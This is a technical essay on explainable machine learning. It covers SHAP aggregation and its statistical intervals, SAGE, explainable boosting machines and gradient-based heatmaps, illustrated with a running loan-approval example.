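Averaging signed SHAP values would be useless for a ranking, because each value measures a departure from the average prediction, and if features are independent, these departures average to zero for every feature. In the loan model, income contributes +0.30, +0.20, −0.20 or −0.30, depending on the type of applicant, and an existing loan contributes +0.05 or −0.05. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.25 for income and 0.05 for the existing loan.

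That ranking is reasonable, but a bar of length 0.05 does not show that having a loan helps high earners and hurts low earners. Averages can also hide a rare, large effect. Suppose that in another model a fraud warning lowers the probability of approval by 0.5, and 1% of applicants have one. Its SHAP value is −0.495 for them and +0.005 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is only 0.01, a fifth of the loan's. Squaring gives more weight to large values, and the mean squared value is about 0.0025 for both features. The choice between absolute values and squares therefore depends partly on how much rare cases should count.

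Analysts often drop features with small average attributions. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that this is safe if the analyst first shuffles the values within each column, so that the average covers combinations of values that never occur together. Hooker and Mentch objected to such unrealistic records, but here they can expose a dependence that real records would hide. The paper still recommends other methods as a first choice for removing features. Sarpong and Commey also warn that a global Shapley score is not automatically a criterion for selecting features, and cite counterexamples.

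### Noise that does not cancel

Suppose a feature has no effect on approval, but each applicant's estimated SHAP value for it contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The signed estimates average to about zero. The absolute values cannot cancel, and their average is

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.040$$

which is close to the 0.05 that the loan earns with a real effect. Averaging over more people does not help. With 10,000 applicants and independent noise, the 95% interval would run from 0.039 to 0.041 and exclude the true value of zero. Strong features suffer much less: the same noise would raise the loan's average from 0.05 to 0.058 and leave income's at 0.25. So the bias mostly affects the lower part of a ranking, where analysts decide what to discard.

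The remedy depends on where the noise comes from. If it is computation error, drawing more samples for each applicant will reduce it. If the model has learned accidental patterns in its training data, the feature does move the model's predictions, so 0.040 correctly describes the model but misrepresents how the feature relates to real outcomes. For this second case, Zhu and colleagues discuss a published correction that shrinks SHAP values on training cases according to how well they agree with values on held-out cases. They also tried using their own intervals to penalise features with unstable importance, which reduced the scores of uninformative features with many distinct values without retraining the model.

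Squaring an estimate also squares its computation error, so the errors are always positive and don't average out. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) avoids this by splitting the random draws into two halves, computing an estimate from each, and multiplying the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they average to zero in the product.

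For example, *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) applied KernelSHAP to 40 models that score claims, pooled about 20,000 SHAP values per feature, and ranked the features by mean absolute value. It added a standard deviation "to quantify variance across models". If this standard deviation comes from the pooled values, as the order of the steps suggests, it also includes differences between claims. Forty identical copies of the loan model would still give income's absolute SHAP values a standard deviation of 0.05.

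Averaging each case's signed values across models before taking absolute values would remove much of the noise. With 40 independent models, the useless feature's score would fall from 0.040 to 0.006. Models that share training data are not independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### An interval for the true average

Whitehouse and colleagues want an interval for mean absolute or mean squared SHAP in the world, not in one fitted model. Their target for a feature is

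$$\theta_p = \mathbb{E}\,|\phi(X)|^p$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the SHAP value that the true average outcome $\mu_0$ would give a person with features $x$. Setting $p=1$ gives the mean absolute value and $p=2$ the mean square.

The obvious estimate replaces $\mu_0$ with a fitted model. Suppose the loan table gives the real approval rates, but the fitted model exaggerates the interaction and is wrong by 0.04 in every cell. For high earners, it predicts 0.94 instead of 0.90 with a loan and 0.66 instead of 0.70 without one. For low earners, it predicts 0.16 instead of 0.20 with a loan and 0.44 instead of 0.40 without one. The loan's SHAP values become ±0.07 instead of ±0.05, and their mean square nearly doubles, from 0.0025 to 0.0049. This bias invalidates the usual interval unless the model's error shrinks faster than is achievable.

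Whitehouse and colleagues' solution is to add two corrections. They take two people at a time, with features $X$ and $X'$, and compute

$$|\hat\phi(X)|^p + \hat\gamma(X)\big[\psi(X,X';\hat\mu) - \hat\phi(X)\big] + \hat\alpha(X')\big[Y' - \hat\mu(X')\big]$$

The term with $\hat\gamma$ corrects errors in the estimated SHAP values $\hat\phi$ by comparing them with $\psi$, the Shapley value calculated directly from the fitted model when the other person supplies all the missing features. The weight $\gamma$ is the derivative of $|\phi|^p$, so it measures how much a small error in $\phi$ changes $|\phi|^p$.

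The term with $\hat\alpha$ uses real outcomes to correct the model's errors. It multiplies the difference between the outcome $Y'$ and the prediction by a weight that reflects how errors for this kind of person would affect the final average. If features are dependent, the weight must also account for how often each combination of features occurs.

In the loan example, the SHAP values are exact for the fitted model, so the $\hat\gamma$ term averages to zero. The weight $\hat\alpha$ is +0.07 for high earners with loans and low earners without them, for whom the model's predictions are 0.04 too high. It is −0.07 for everyone else, for whom the predictions are 0.04 too low. The correction is −0.07 × 0.04 = −0.0028, which lowers the estimate from 0.0049 to 0.0021. The remaining error is 0.0004, a sixth of the original error.

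To get an interval, the analyst fits $\hat\mu$, $\hat\phi$ and the weights on one part of the data and averages the formula over all pairs of people in the other part. The average is approximately normal in large samples, so the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

### The corner at zero

Mean absolute SHAP needs an extra step because the absolute value has a corner at zero. Its derivative jumps from −1 to +1 there, so a tiny error in a SHAP value near zero can reverse the weight $\gamma$. Assuming that no SHAP values lie near zero would be unrealistic, since a feature may well be irrelevant to some people. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|\phi|$ with

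$$|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$$

which is smooth and still exactly zero at zero. With $\beta = 100$, a SHAP value of 0.05 stays at 0.050, while a value of 0.005 shrinks to 0.002. A larger $\beta$ reduces this distortion but brings back the sharp corner, so $\beta$ has to grow with the sample at a suitable rate. If small SHAP values are not unusually concentrated near zero, it should grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ and more slowly than $n^{1/2}$.

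The method assumes that records are independent, that outcomes are bounded, and that any mixture of two people's features could occur in reality. The last assumption fails if, for instance, no low earner ever has a loan. For the mean square, the estimated SHAP values must approach the true ones faster than $n^{-1/4}$. For the mean absolute value, the smoothing requires a faster rate, roughly $n^{-3/8}$ under the same condition on small SHAP values. If a feature is irrelevant to everyone, the normal approximation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which sometimes makes the intervals too wide.

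They prove that coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, but they report no simulations of coverage. Their experiment tests how well neural networks learn the SHAP values of one feature out of five, with and without a version of the same corrections. As the sample grew from 500 to 20,000, the mean squared error fell from 0.681 to 0.141 with the corrections and from 1.745 to 0.288 without them. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the corrections, because the corrected version also used all the data for both of its networks, while the uncorrected version split the data in half.

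These figures give some reason for caution about the intervals. The square root of the corrected error fell roughly as $n^{-0.21}$, which is near the rate required for mean squared SHAP but much slower than the rate required for mean absolute SHAP, the more popular measure. Two endpoints and six random seeds are too few to establish the rate, and a better-tuned network might learn faster. Still, practitioners have reason to check the intervals' coverage in simulations before relying on the method.

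### Importance as predictive power

An alternative is to define global importance by how much a feature improves predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which starts from the error of always predicting the average and asks how much the model reduces it when it has only the features in a set $S$:

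$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathbb{E}[f(X)], Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the error measure and $f_S$ is the model's average prediction given the features in $S$. SAGE uses the Shapley formula to divide the total reduction in error among the features.

In the loan model, with squared error and correct probabilities, knowing income alone reduces the error by 0.0625, knowing loan status alone does not reduce it, and knowing both reduces it by 0.0725. SAGE assigns loan status 0.005, half of the extra 0.01 gained by knowing both rather than income alone, and assigns income the remaining 0.0675.

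Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, use the best possible model for each set of features instead of one fitted model. Suppose the bank's form also records a coin toss, and its fitted model adds 0.05 to the approval probability for heads and subtracts 0.05 for tails. The measures then differ sharply:

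| | Income | Existing loan | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP of the fitted model | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean squared SHAP of the fitted model | 0.065 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| SAGE | 0.0675 | 0.005 | −0.0025 |
| Williamson and Feng's population importance | 0.0675 | 0.005 | 0 |

Only SAGE shows that the coin toss makes this model's predictions worse. Covert and colleagues used the same property to find corrupted data. When they shifted the month by one in a bank's marketing records, the month's SAGE value dropped well below its earlier level. SAGE was barely better than permutation importance as a guide to which features are useful for retraining. The correlation between total importance and the retrained models' performance was higher for SAGE on four of five datasets, but by at most 0.003.

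### How those measures get their intervals

SAGE estimates importance by drawing random cases and random orders of features. As with KernelSHAP, the software can track the remaining sampling error as it runs and convert it into a confidence interval. The interval reflects only this computation error, so running the program overnight would shrink it to almost nothing, even if the bank had records of only 200 people. According to Gnasso, the *xplainfi* package does not offer such intervals for statistical inference because nobody has established their coverage. In practice, SAGE also fills in missing features by the marginal rule, although its definition uses the conditional one.

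Williamson and Feng account for more sources of error. With $n$ records, they sample a number of feature sets proportional to $n$, train a model on each distinct set, and measure its performance on cases it was not trained on. A weighted regression, like KernelSHAP's, turns these performances into Shapley values. The variance of the result has two parts, one from the finite number of records and one from sampling only some of the feature sets. Sampling more feature sets reduces only the second part, so the interval still reflects the uncertainty from the finite number of records.

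Their estimates need no correction like that of Whitehouse and colleagues, who explain why. Population importance compares the best possible models, and near the best model a small mistake barely changes performance, just as a small step near the top of a hill barely changes one's height. The next table shows this for the loan, assuming unlimited test data and an exact model for income alone:

| Estimate for the loan | True value | Model wrong by 0.04 in each cell | Model wrong by 0.02 in each cell |
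|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared SHAP, fitted model plugged in | 0.0025 | 0.0049 | 0.0036 |
| Mean squared SHAP, corrected | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 0.0024 |
| Population importance | 0.0050 | 0.0042 | 0.0048 |

Halving the model's error roughly halves the error of the plug-in estimate but quarters the error of the other two. Williamson and Feng still require each model's error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

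Their measure and leave-out importance also treat correlated features differently. If 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners have loans, the loan's leave-out importance falls to 0.006, while its population importance rises to 0.014 because loan status now helps predict approval when income is unknown. Two identical features share the credit equally under their measure, whereas both get zero under leave-out importance. However, Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, point out that a feature highly correlated with many others will have a Shapley value near zero.

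Testing whether a global importance is exactly zero is difficult when the measure cannot be negative, because zero is then at the edge of its range, where standard approximations break down. Morzywołek and colleagues, who study which patient characteristics change the effect of a treatment, address this by testing the local values directly. They smooth the importance of a characteristic as a function of the patient and test whether that function is zero for everyone.

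Mean absolute SHAP lacks a coverage study, but Gnasso provides one for a different quantity, each feature's contribution to the variance of a model's predictions under the conditional rule. In simulations with 500 cases, 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time. The main test was easy because it used a known linear model and five independent, normally distributed features.

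### The φ-table

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ranking by mean absolute SHAP and adds the direction of each feature's effect, which the ranking lacks. The method selects the top features, puts everything on a common scale, and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions. For each feature, the table lists the SHAP importance, the regression coefficient, a confidence interval and a p-value. It also gives the regression's fidelity, which is the share of variation in the predictions that it explains, and a score for how stable the coefficients are across resamples of the cases.

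For the original loan model, the table would give income a coefficient of 0.93 and the loan a coefficient of zero, with a fidelity of 0.86. The reader would learn that the loan matters but has no overall direction, which is an improvement on the plain ranking but still doesn't show whom a loan helps. On real bicycle rental data, 36% of the selected features had intervals that included zero, and fidelity was only 0.40.

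The coin toss shows that these statistics describe the model rather than the world. With 1,000 applicants, the φ-table would show a highly significant coefficient of 0.18 for the coin, with an interval of about 0.16 to 0.21, and no significant coefficient for the loan. Both results are correct for the model's predictions, but someone who read them as findings about creditworthiness would be wrong about both features. The coin's p-value would also keep falling as the bank ran more applicants through the model, even if the bank never learned another outcome.

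Kim and colleagues state that the statistics describe the fitted model, and that the intervals don't account for SHAP having selected the features. They tested coverage on seven datasets, using the regression coefficients from the full sample as the truth. Coverage was between 97% and 100% on six datasets but only 75% on California house prices, where the regression also fit poorly and erratically.

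### Are population intervals the most defensible?

Whitehouse and colleagues argue that measures of the true process may be preferable to measures of one model, for example when doctors decide which patient attributes to consider before giving a risky drug. They are right about such questions, because a hospital deciding which measurements to collect should not get a different answer just because it switched from a random forest to a neural network. Williamson and Feng found similar importance estimates with different learning algorithms when predicting deaths in intensive care.

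Population intervals estimate the wrong quantity for an audit. The coin toss has zero population importance, yet the bank's model gives applicants who toss tails a probability 0.10 lower than those who toss heads. A regulator who saw only the population figure would miss this difference, and the omission would be serious if the feature were a protected characteristic irrelevant to repayment.

Population intervals also depend on more assumptions than intervals for a fixed model. An auditor can check a SAGE interval by running the sampler again, but nobody can directly check whether a network is approaching the unknown $\mu_0$ fast enough. Population intervals also still depend on the missing-feature rule. They are therefore the most defensible choice for learning about a population if the assumptions are plausible and simulations support the coverage, but they are not better in general.

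None of these intervals shows why a particular applicant was refused. The fraud-warning feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.01, but its value for the applicant with a warning is −0.495. Adding a million records would only narrow the interval around the mean.

Whitehouse and colleagues cite a method that gives an interval for a single person's SHAP value, although it converges more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. It too estimates the true relation between features and outcomes. The applicant could use it to learn how a fraud warning relates to approval among similar people, but it would not explain why this bank's model gave the applicant a low score.

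## Explainable boosting machines: a model that is its own explanation

The methods so far explain an already trained model. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a model that people can read directly, because it adds up one curve per feature. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced models of this kind, called generalised additive models, in the 1980s. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presented Microsoft's software for building them from small decision trees.

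### One curve per feature

An EBM has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a baseline and each $f_j$ is the curve for one feature. For numerical outcomes the link function $g$ changes nothing. For yes/no outcomes it converts probabilities to log-odds, so that adding contributions can never give a probability above 1.

Boosting builds the curves from many small trees, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. An EBM fits each tree to a single feature and cycles through the features. Working directly with probabilities, the loan model first predicts 0.55 for everyone. High earners are on average 0.25 above that and low earners 0.25 below. With the software's default learning rate of 0.04, the first income tree adds 0.01 for high earners and subtracts 0.01 for low earners. The first loan tree adds nothing because there is no average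 difference to correct. The next income tree corrects part of the remaining gap of 0.24, and after 100 rounds the income curve has reached ±0.246.

Adding up all the trees for one feature gives a step function, which the software stores as a lookup table. A plot of the table is the global explanation. Looking up one applicant's values gives each feature's contribution. These contributions are the local explanation, and they add up exactly to the prediction. Neither explanation uses sampling or a surrogate, so computation error and surrogate misfit are both zero.

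For yes/no outcomes, the contributions add up in log-odds, which are hard to interpret. A contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but it raises a probability of 90% only to 96%.

### A flat curve for the loan

Suppose the loan table gives the real approval rates. An EBM with only the two curves then becomes the additive stand-in $0.3 + 0.5\,I$, so its loan curve is flat. Switching to log-odds gives the same predictions. A low earner with a loan would learn that the loan contributed nothing. This explanation is perfectly faithful to the model, since paying off the loan would not change the prediction. But the model is wrong, because in reality the loan lowers this applicant's chance of approval by 0.2.

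The fitted loan curve can be more misleading than a flat one. If three quarters of applicants were high earners, it would rise by 0.1 for everybody, and low earners would wrongly conclude that having a loan helped them.

EBMs can also include terms for pairs of features, which fixes the problem here:

| Low earner with a loan | Curves only | With a pair term |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.55 | 0.55 |
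| Income | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Existing loan | 0 | 0 |
| Income and loan together | – | −0.10 |
| Prediction | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The loan curve is still flat, so a reader has to find the loan's role in the pair plot. This division between curves and pairs is partly a convention. The loan model's original formula gives the loan its own term, $-0.2L$. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) explain in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that pair terms can absorb effects from single features unless the software imposes a rule, such as requiring every term to average zero.

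The software must also select which pairs of features to include. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the default number of pairs is 0.9 times the number of features, so a model with 20 features includes 18 of the 190 possible pairs. The software includes interactions among three or more features only if the user specifies them.

### The usual error bars

By default, the software trains 16 versions of the model, each on a random 85% of the data. It averages their curves and draws their standard deviation as error bars. InterpretML's *What the FAQ* describes these bars as "rough estimates". They are useful for spotting regions with little data. In census records, for example, the bars on the age curve widen above 70, where there are few people.

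The bars show a form of refitting variance but understate it, as other estimates from overlapping refits do. For a simple average, such as the approval rate in one bin of a feature, the standard deviation between random 85% samples is $\sqrt{0.15/0.85} \approx 0.42$ times the true standard error. A bar extending that far on either side of the estimate would contain the true average about a third of the time. Real curves are more complicated than averages, but it would still be a mistake to read the bars as 95% intervals.

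They also can't reveal a missing interaction. All 16 versions of the two-curve loan model would have a nearly flat loan curve, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that loans don't matter.

### Averaging trees instead of summing them

In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues replace the repeated fits with a formula. The difficulty is that nobody knows how ordinary boosting behaves statistically as the data grow, so they change the algorithm. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree $t_b$ to the model, while theirs keeps a running average:

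$$\text{ordinary: } f_b = f_{b-1} + \lambda t_b \qquad\quad \text{averaged: } f_b = \frac{b-1}{b}\,f_{b-1} + \frac{\lambda}{b}\,t_b$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. The averaged version settles down instead of continuing to fit noise, so users do not have to decide when to stop.

But the averaged curve settles at the wrong height. If the income curve should be at 0.25 for high earners and $\lambda = 1$, the first tree fits the whole 0.25. No error remains, so the second tree is zero and the average drops to 0.125. The third tree fits the missing 0.125, which keeps the average at 0.125, and so does every later tree. In general, the curve converges to $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ times its proper height, so the algorithm multiplies it by $(1+\lambda)/\lambda$ to correct this.

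Another version fits each feature's trees to the errors left by all the other features' curves. Every income tree then gives 0.25, so their average is also 0.25 and needs no rescaling. Fang and colleagues use this leave-one-out version in their main tests because it handles related features better.

### From trees to weights

Because each tree predicts a leaf average, the weight on a training record, averaged over many trees, depends on how often it shares a leaf with the new case. This makes the weight a measure of similarity, or kernel. Fang and colleagues prove that the averaged model converges to kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts from similar records and applies a penalty that shrinks the fit. For the rescaled version, feature $k$'s fitted values before rescaling are

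$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_k = \mathbf{J}\mathbf{K}^{(k)}\big[\lambda^{-1}\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{J}\mathbf{K}\big]^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ holds the outcomes, $\mathbf{K}^{(k)}$ holds the average weights from feature $k$'s trees, and $\mathbf{K}$ is the sum of these matrices over all features. $\mathbf{J}$ subtracts the mean, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix.

Every point on a curve is therefore a weighted sum of outcomes, $\sum_i r_i y_i$. If each outcome contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the sum is $\sigma^2\sum_i r_i^2$. When no single record dominates, a central limit theorem makes the sum approximately normal. The 95% interval for the curve at $x$ is then

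$$\frac{1}{c}\left[\hat f_k(x) \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i(x)^2}\right]$$

where $c$ is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for the rescaled version and 1 for the leave-one-out version. The width shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

This interval is meant to cover the true curve. Multiplying its width by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a "reproduction interval" for the curve obtained by retraining on a new dataset. It is wider because both the old and the new estimates vary. Adding the noise of a single outcome gives a prediction interval for one new case.

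Calculating the weights directly would require solving a system with one equation per record. But this implementation of EBMs sorts each feature's values into at most a few hundred bins, and records in the same bin are interchangeable, so the system needs only one equation per bin. After training, preparing the intervals takes on the order of $pm^3$ steps for $p$ features with $m$ bins each, however many records the bank has. Training still takes longer with more data.

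### What the theorem assumes

The intervals require the true relationship to be additive. If it is not, as with loans, the interval is for the wrong curve. With 1,000 applicants, the formula would give the loan curve a height of zero plus or minus about 0.03, and more data would only narrow that interval. Strictly, the theory does not yet cover yes/no outcomes like approvals, because it assumes the same noise variance for everyone. It also does not yet provide intervals for a pair term that shares features with the curves, which the loan model requires.

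The trees' splits must also be independent of the outcomes used to fill their leaves. Otherwise the weights $r_i$ depend on the noise, and the variance formula no longer holds. An analyst can ensure this independence by choosing the splits on one part of the data and filling the leaves from another. Fang and colleagues report that their algorithms tend to work well even without this precaution.

Finally, the features cannot overlap too much. The fast, rescaled version requires the features' curves to be nearly uncorrelated unless the learning rate is very small. The leave-one-out version only limits how similar any two features' averaging patterns can be, but this limit gets stricter as features are added. With 20 features, the similarity must be below 1/19, where 1 means the patterns are identical.

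### How well the intervals cover

Fang and colleagues compared their leave-one-out version with an ordinary EBM refitted on 250 bootstrap samples. They used simulated additive data with 1,000 records and repeated each setting ten times:

| Features | Bootstrap EBM: coverage | Bootstrap EBM: width | New method: coverage | New method: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 0.39 | 95% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.55 | 95% | 3.07 |
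| 15 | 45% | 0.68 | 95% | 3.52 |
| 20 | 51% | 0.80 | 95% | 3.90 |

The new method was also faster, taking 3 seconds instead of 26 with five features. But its predictions were worse, with a typical error of 0.66 against the ordinary EBM's 0.51 with five features, and 1.00 against 0.58 with twenty. Some of the extra width therefore reflects a less accurate model.

The comparison may also be unfair to the bootstrap. These coverage figures are for the whole prediction, not for single curves. The ordinary EBM's error hardly grows with the number of features, which suggests that most of it is noise in individual outcomes. If so, the test counted how often intervals contained new outcomes. Bootstrap intervals would fail that test because they describe the average outcome and leave out the noise.

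Coverage was also about 95% on four real datasets with 95 to 127 features. This must be coverage of outcomes, because the true curves in real data are unknown. On the largest dataset, with 50,000 records, training took 29 seconds instead of more than an hour, but the reported error was 0.142, compared with 0.013 for the ordinary EBM. Fang and colleagues do not discuss this tenfold difference, which may be due to a misprint.

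The evidence on coverage for the curves themselves, which are the explanation, comes from one simulated function of four features, where the reported coverage was good. The theory is a clear improvement on the usual error bars, but an analyst should run simulations that resemble their data before relying on it.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and that people should build interpretable models instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and argues that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

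The argument from faithfulness is strong because an EBM's lookup tables don't depend on a neighbourhood width or a missing-feature rule. LIME gave the low earner's loan a coefficient between −0.16 and 0, depending on the width, and SHAP values depend on the rule. Because the tables are readable, users can also correct an implausible effect by editing them, and they know exactly which predictions will change.

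### How much accuracy does it cost?

Nori and colleagues' original comparison used five datasets and default settings, and EBMs performed about as well as boosted trees. Much larger comparisons now exist. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the October 2026 leaderboard of *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark for tabular data, with 99 methods and 51 datasets. The last column below shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, on average:

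| Method | Elo rating | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 23% |
| Linear model | 988 | 34% |

All but the first are tuned ensembles. Elo ratings come from chess, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. By that formula LightGBM should beat an EBM on 71% of datasets, though usually not by much, since the table implies that LightGBM's error is about 4% lower. The more readable EBM falls further behind on numerical outcomes, where LightGBM should win 89% of the time.

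Pretrained networks have changed this debate. When Rudin wrote, the main rivals to EBMs on tabular data were boosted trees and forests, and EBMs are still close to them in accuracy. Pretrained networks have learned from many other tables and predict outcomes for a new one from its examples. The best of them has an implied error roughly a sixth lower than an EBM's, so a bank that insisted on an EBM today would give up more accuracy than it would have then.

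Additive models do better in other comparisons. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets and found that the difference in performance between the two was often modest. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built an additive model that ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on 300 datasets. On 40 regression datasets, it also lost less accuracy than LightGBM when the test cases came from a region missing from the training data. However, their model includes a term for every pair of features, so 20 features produce 190 pair plots.

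A particular bank cannot choose a model from averages over datasets alone. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring whether more complex ones predict better. On the loan data, the two-curve EBM has a squared error of 0.185 and a flexible model has 0.175, so the bank would have a reason to look for a missing interaction.

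### Correlated features and jagged curves

Readable curves can still mislead when features are correlated. Suppose again that the bank records income in both euros and dollars. An EBM that takes features in turn gives each curve about half of the effect, ±0.125. The predictions would be the same if one curve had the whole effect, or if any amount were added to one curve and subtracted from the other. The usual error bars would still be narrow, because every refit splits the effect the same way.

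*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes penalising correlations between the fitted curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John reply that this does not make the curves meaningful. With two identical features, the penalised model uses only one, chosen arbitrarily. In their simulation, swapping a feature that directly affected the outcome for one that merely predicted it raised the error only slightly, from 0.528 to 0.539. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that additive models fitted by different algorithms can contradict each other even when they are equally accurate.

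An EBM can still be called faithful despite this objection, because the euro and dollar tables describe how the bank's model calculates its score, which is what an applicant contesting a refusal needs. But the objection is a reason not to read any single curve as a fact about income.

Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the curves and pair plots EBMs learn are too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

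### Text and images

EBMs depend on features that mean the same thing in every case. Income does, but a given pixel may show a face in one photograph and the sky in another, so a curve for its brightness would explain nothing. Words have a similar problem, since "good" counts in favour of a film but not in the phrase "not good", and longer sentences need interactions among many words at once. Microsoft's software does not support explanations for images or text. Rudin does give an example from computer vision where an interpretable model could replace a black box, so the case for such models does not rest on additive curves alone. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep neural networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, and these networks have no lookup tables to read.

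## Heatmaps and concept tests for neural networks

Two kinds of model-specific explanation use a deep network's gradients, which software can calculate exactly. A heatmap, or saliency map, is a local explanation that marks which pixels mattered for one image. A concept test is a global explanation that estimates whether something people recognise, such as stripes, generally raises the network's score for a class, such as zebras. Heatmaps usually come out the same on every run, unlike concept tests, but this difference is a poor guide to which method to trust.

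### Gradients, baselines and references

Gradient saliency is the derivative $\partial S/\partial x$ of the network's score for one class, $S(x)$, with respect to each component of the input $x$. It describes only how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1, and then stay flat. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero even though the pixel is the reason the score is 1.

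Integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the input with a baseline $b$, often a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line between them. Pixel $i$ gets the attribution

$$A_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i S\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\,dt$$

where $\partial_i S$ is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel.

The pixel's gradient averages 0.5 between 0 and 2, so its attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions of all pixels add up to the input's score minus the baseline's.

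Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed alongside KernelSHAP, approximates SHAP values. For each unit in the network, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, both measured from a reference input. It multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, multiplies the result by each pixel's difference from the reference, and averages over a sample of references. The example pixel gets a score of 1 when the reference brightness is 0, and a score of 0 when it is 2, because the pixel then matches the reference. The average is 0.5.

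### No variation between runs

For a fixed network and baseline, these methods return the same heatmap every time, so their computation error is zero. (SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the image, is an exception.) The repeatability can suggest a certainty that the heatmaps have not earned. Suppose a network computes the loan formula and also accepts values between 0 and 1. For a high earner with a loan, it gives:

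| Method | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline is a low earner without a loan | 0.50 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline is halfway on both features | 0.30 | 0.05 |

All three rows are exact, and the last happens to match the SHAP values. The baseline serves as a rule for handling missing features, and rerunning the program cannot show how much the results depend on it.

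Rerunning the calculation can also fail to reveal numerical errors. Software usually approximates the integral with an average over a number of steps. With ten steps, each evaluated at its far end, the middle row becomes 0.52 and 0.02, which add up to 0.54 instead of 0.50. Every rerun would repeat this error, but checking the sum reveals it.

### Heatmaps from many networks

To measure how much a heatmap varies, researchers compute it for several versions of a network. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) compares four ways to produce the versions. A deep ensemble trains several copies from different random starting weights. Dropout switches off random units at prediction time, and DropConnect switches off random connections. Flipout is a Bayesian method that draws the weights from fitted normal distributions. For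 each pixel, the paper reports the mean attribution, the standard deviation, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

They used small photographs (CIFAR-10), facial expressions (FER+) and California house prices. On images, they compared integrated gradients with Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Guided Backpropagation varied less, and they concluded that it gives useful and highly confident explanations with any of the four methods. On house prices, it also varied somewhat less than LIME.

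The coefficient of variation is hard to interpret for heatmaps. Attributions can be positive or negative, so a pixel whose mean is near zero can have a very large coefficient even if it hardly varies. The paper's formula for the standard deviation also lacks a square root. If the software follows the formula, the coefficient depends on the units, so multiplying every attribution by 100 would also multiply the coefficient by 100.

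Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also measured quality by adding or deleting pixels in order of importance and tracking the class score. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, integrated gradients did slightly better on insertion and Guided Backpropagation did better on deletion. This was true for all four ways of producing versions, so these tests give no clear reason to prefer the less variable method.

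In *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025) perturb either the input or the final layer's weights with normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, instead of retraining, and measure how much the explanation varies. They compare the measured variation with a linear approximation, $\sigma^2 J J^\top$, where $J$ contains the rate at which each part of the explanation changes with each perturbed input value or weight.

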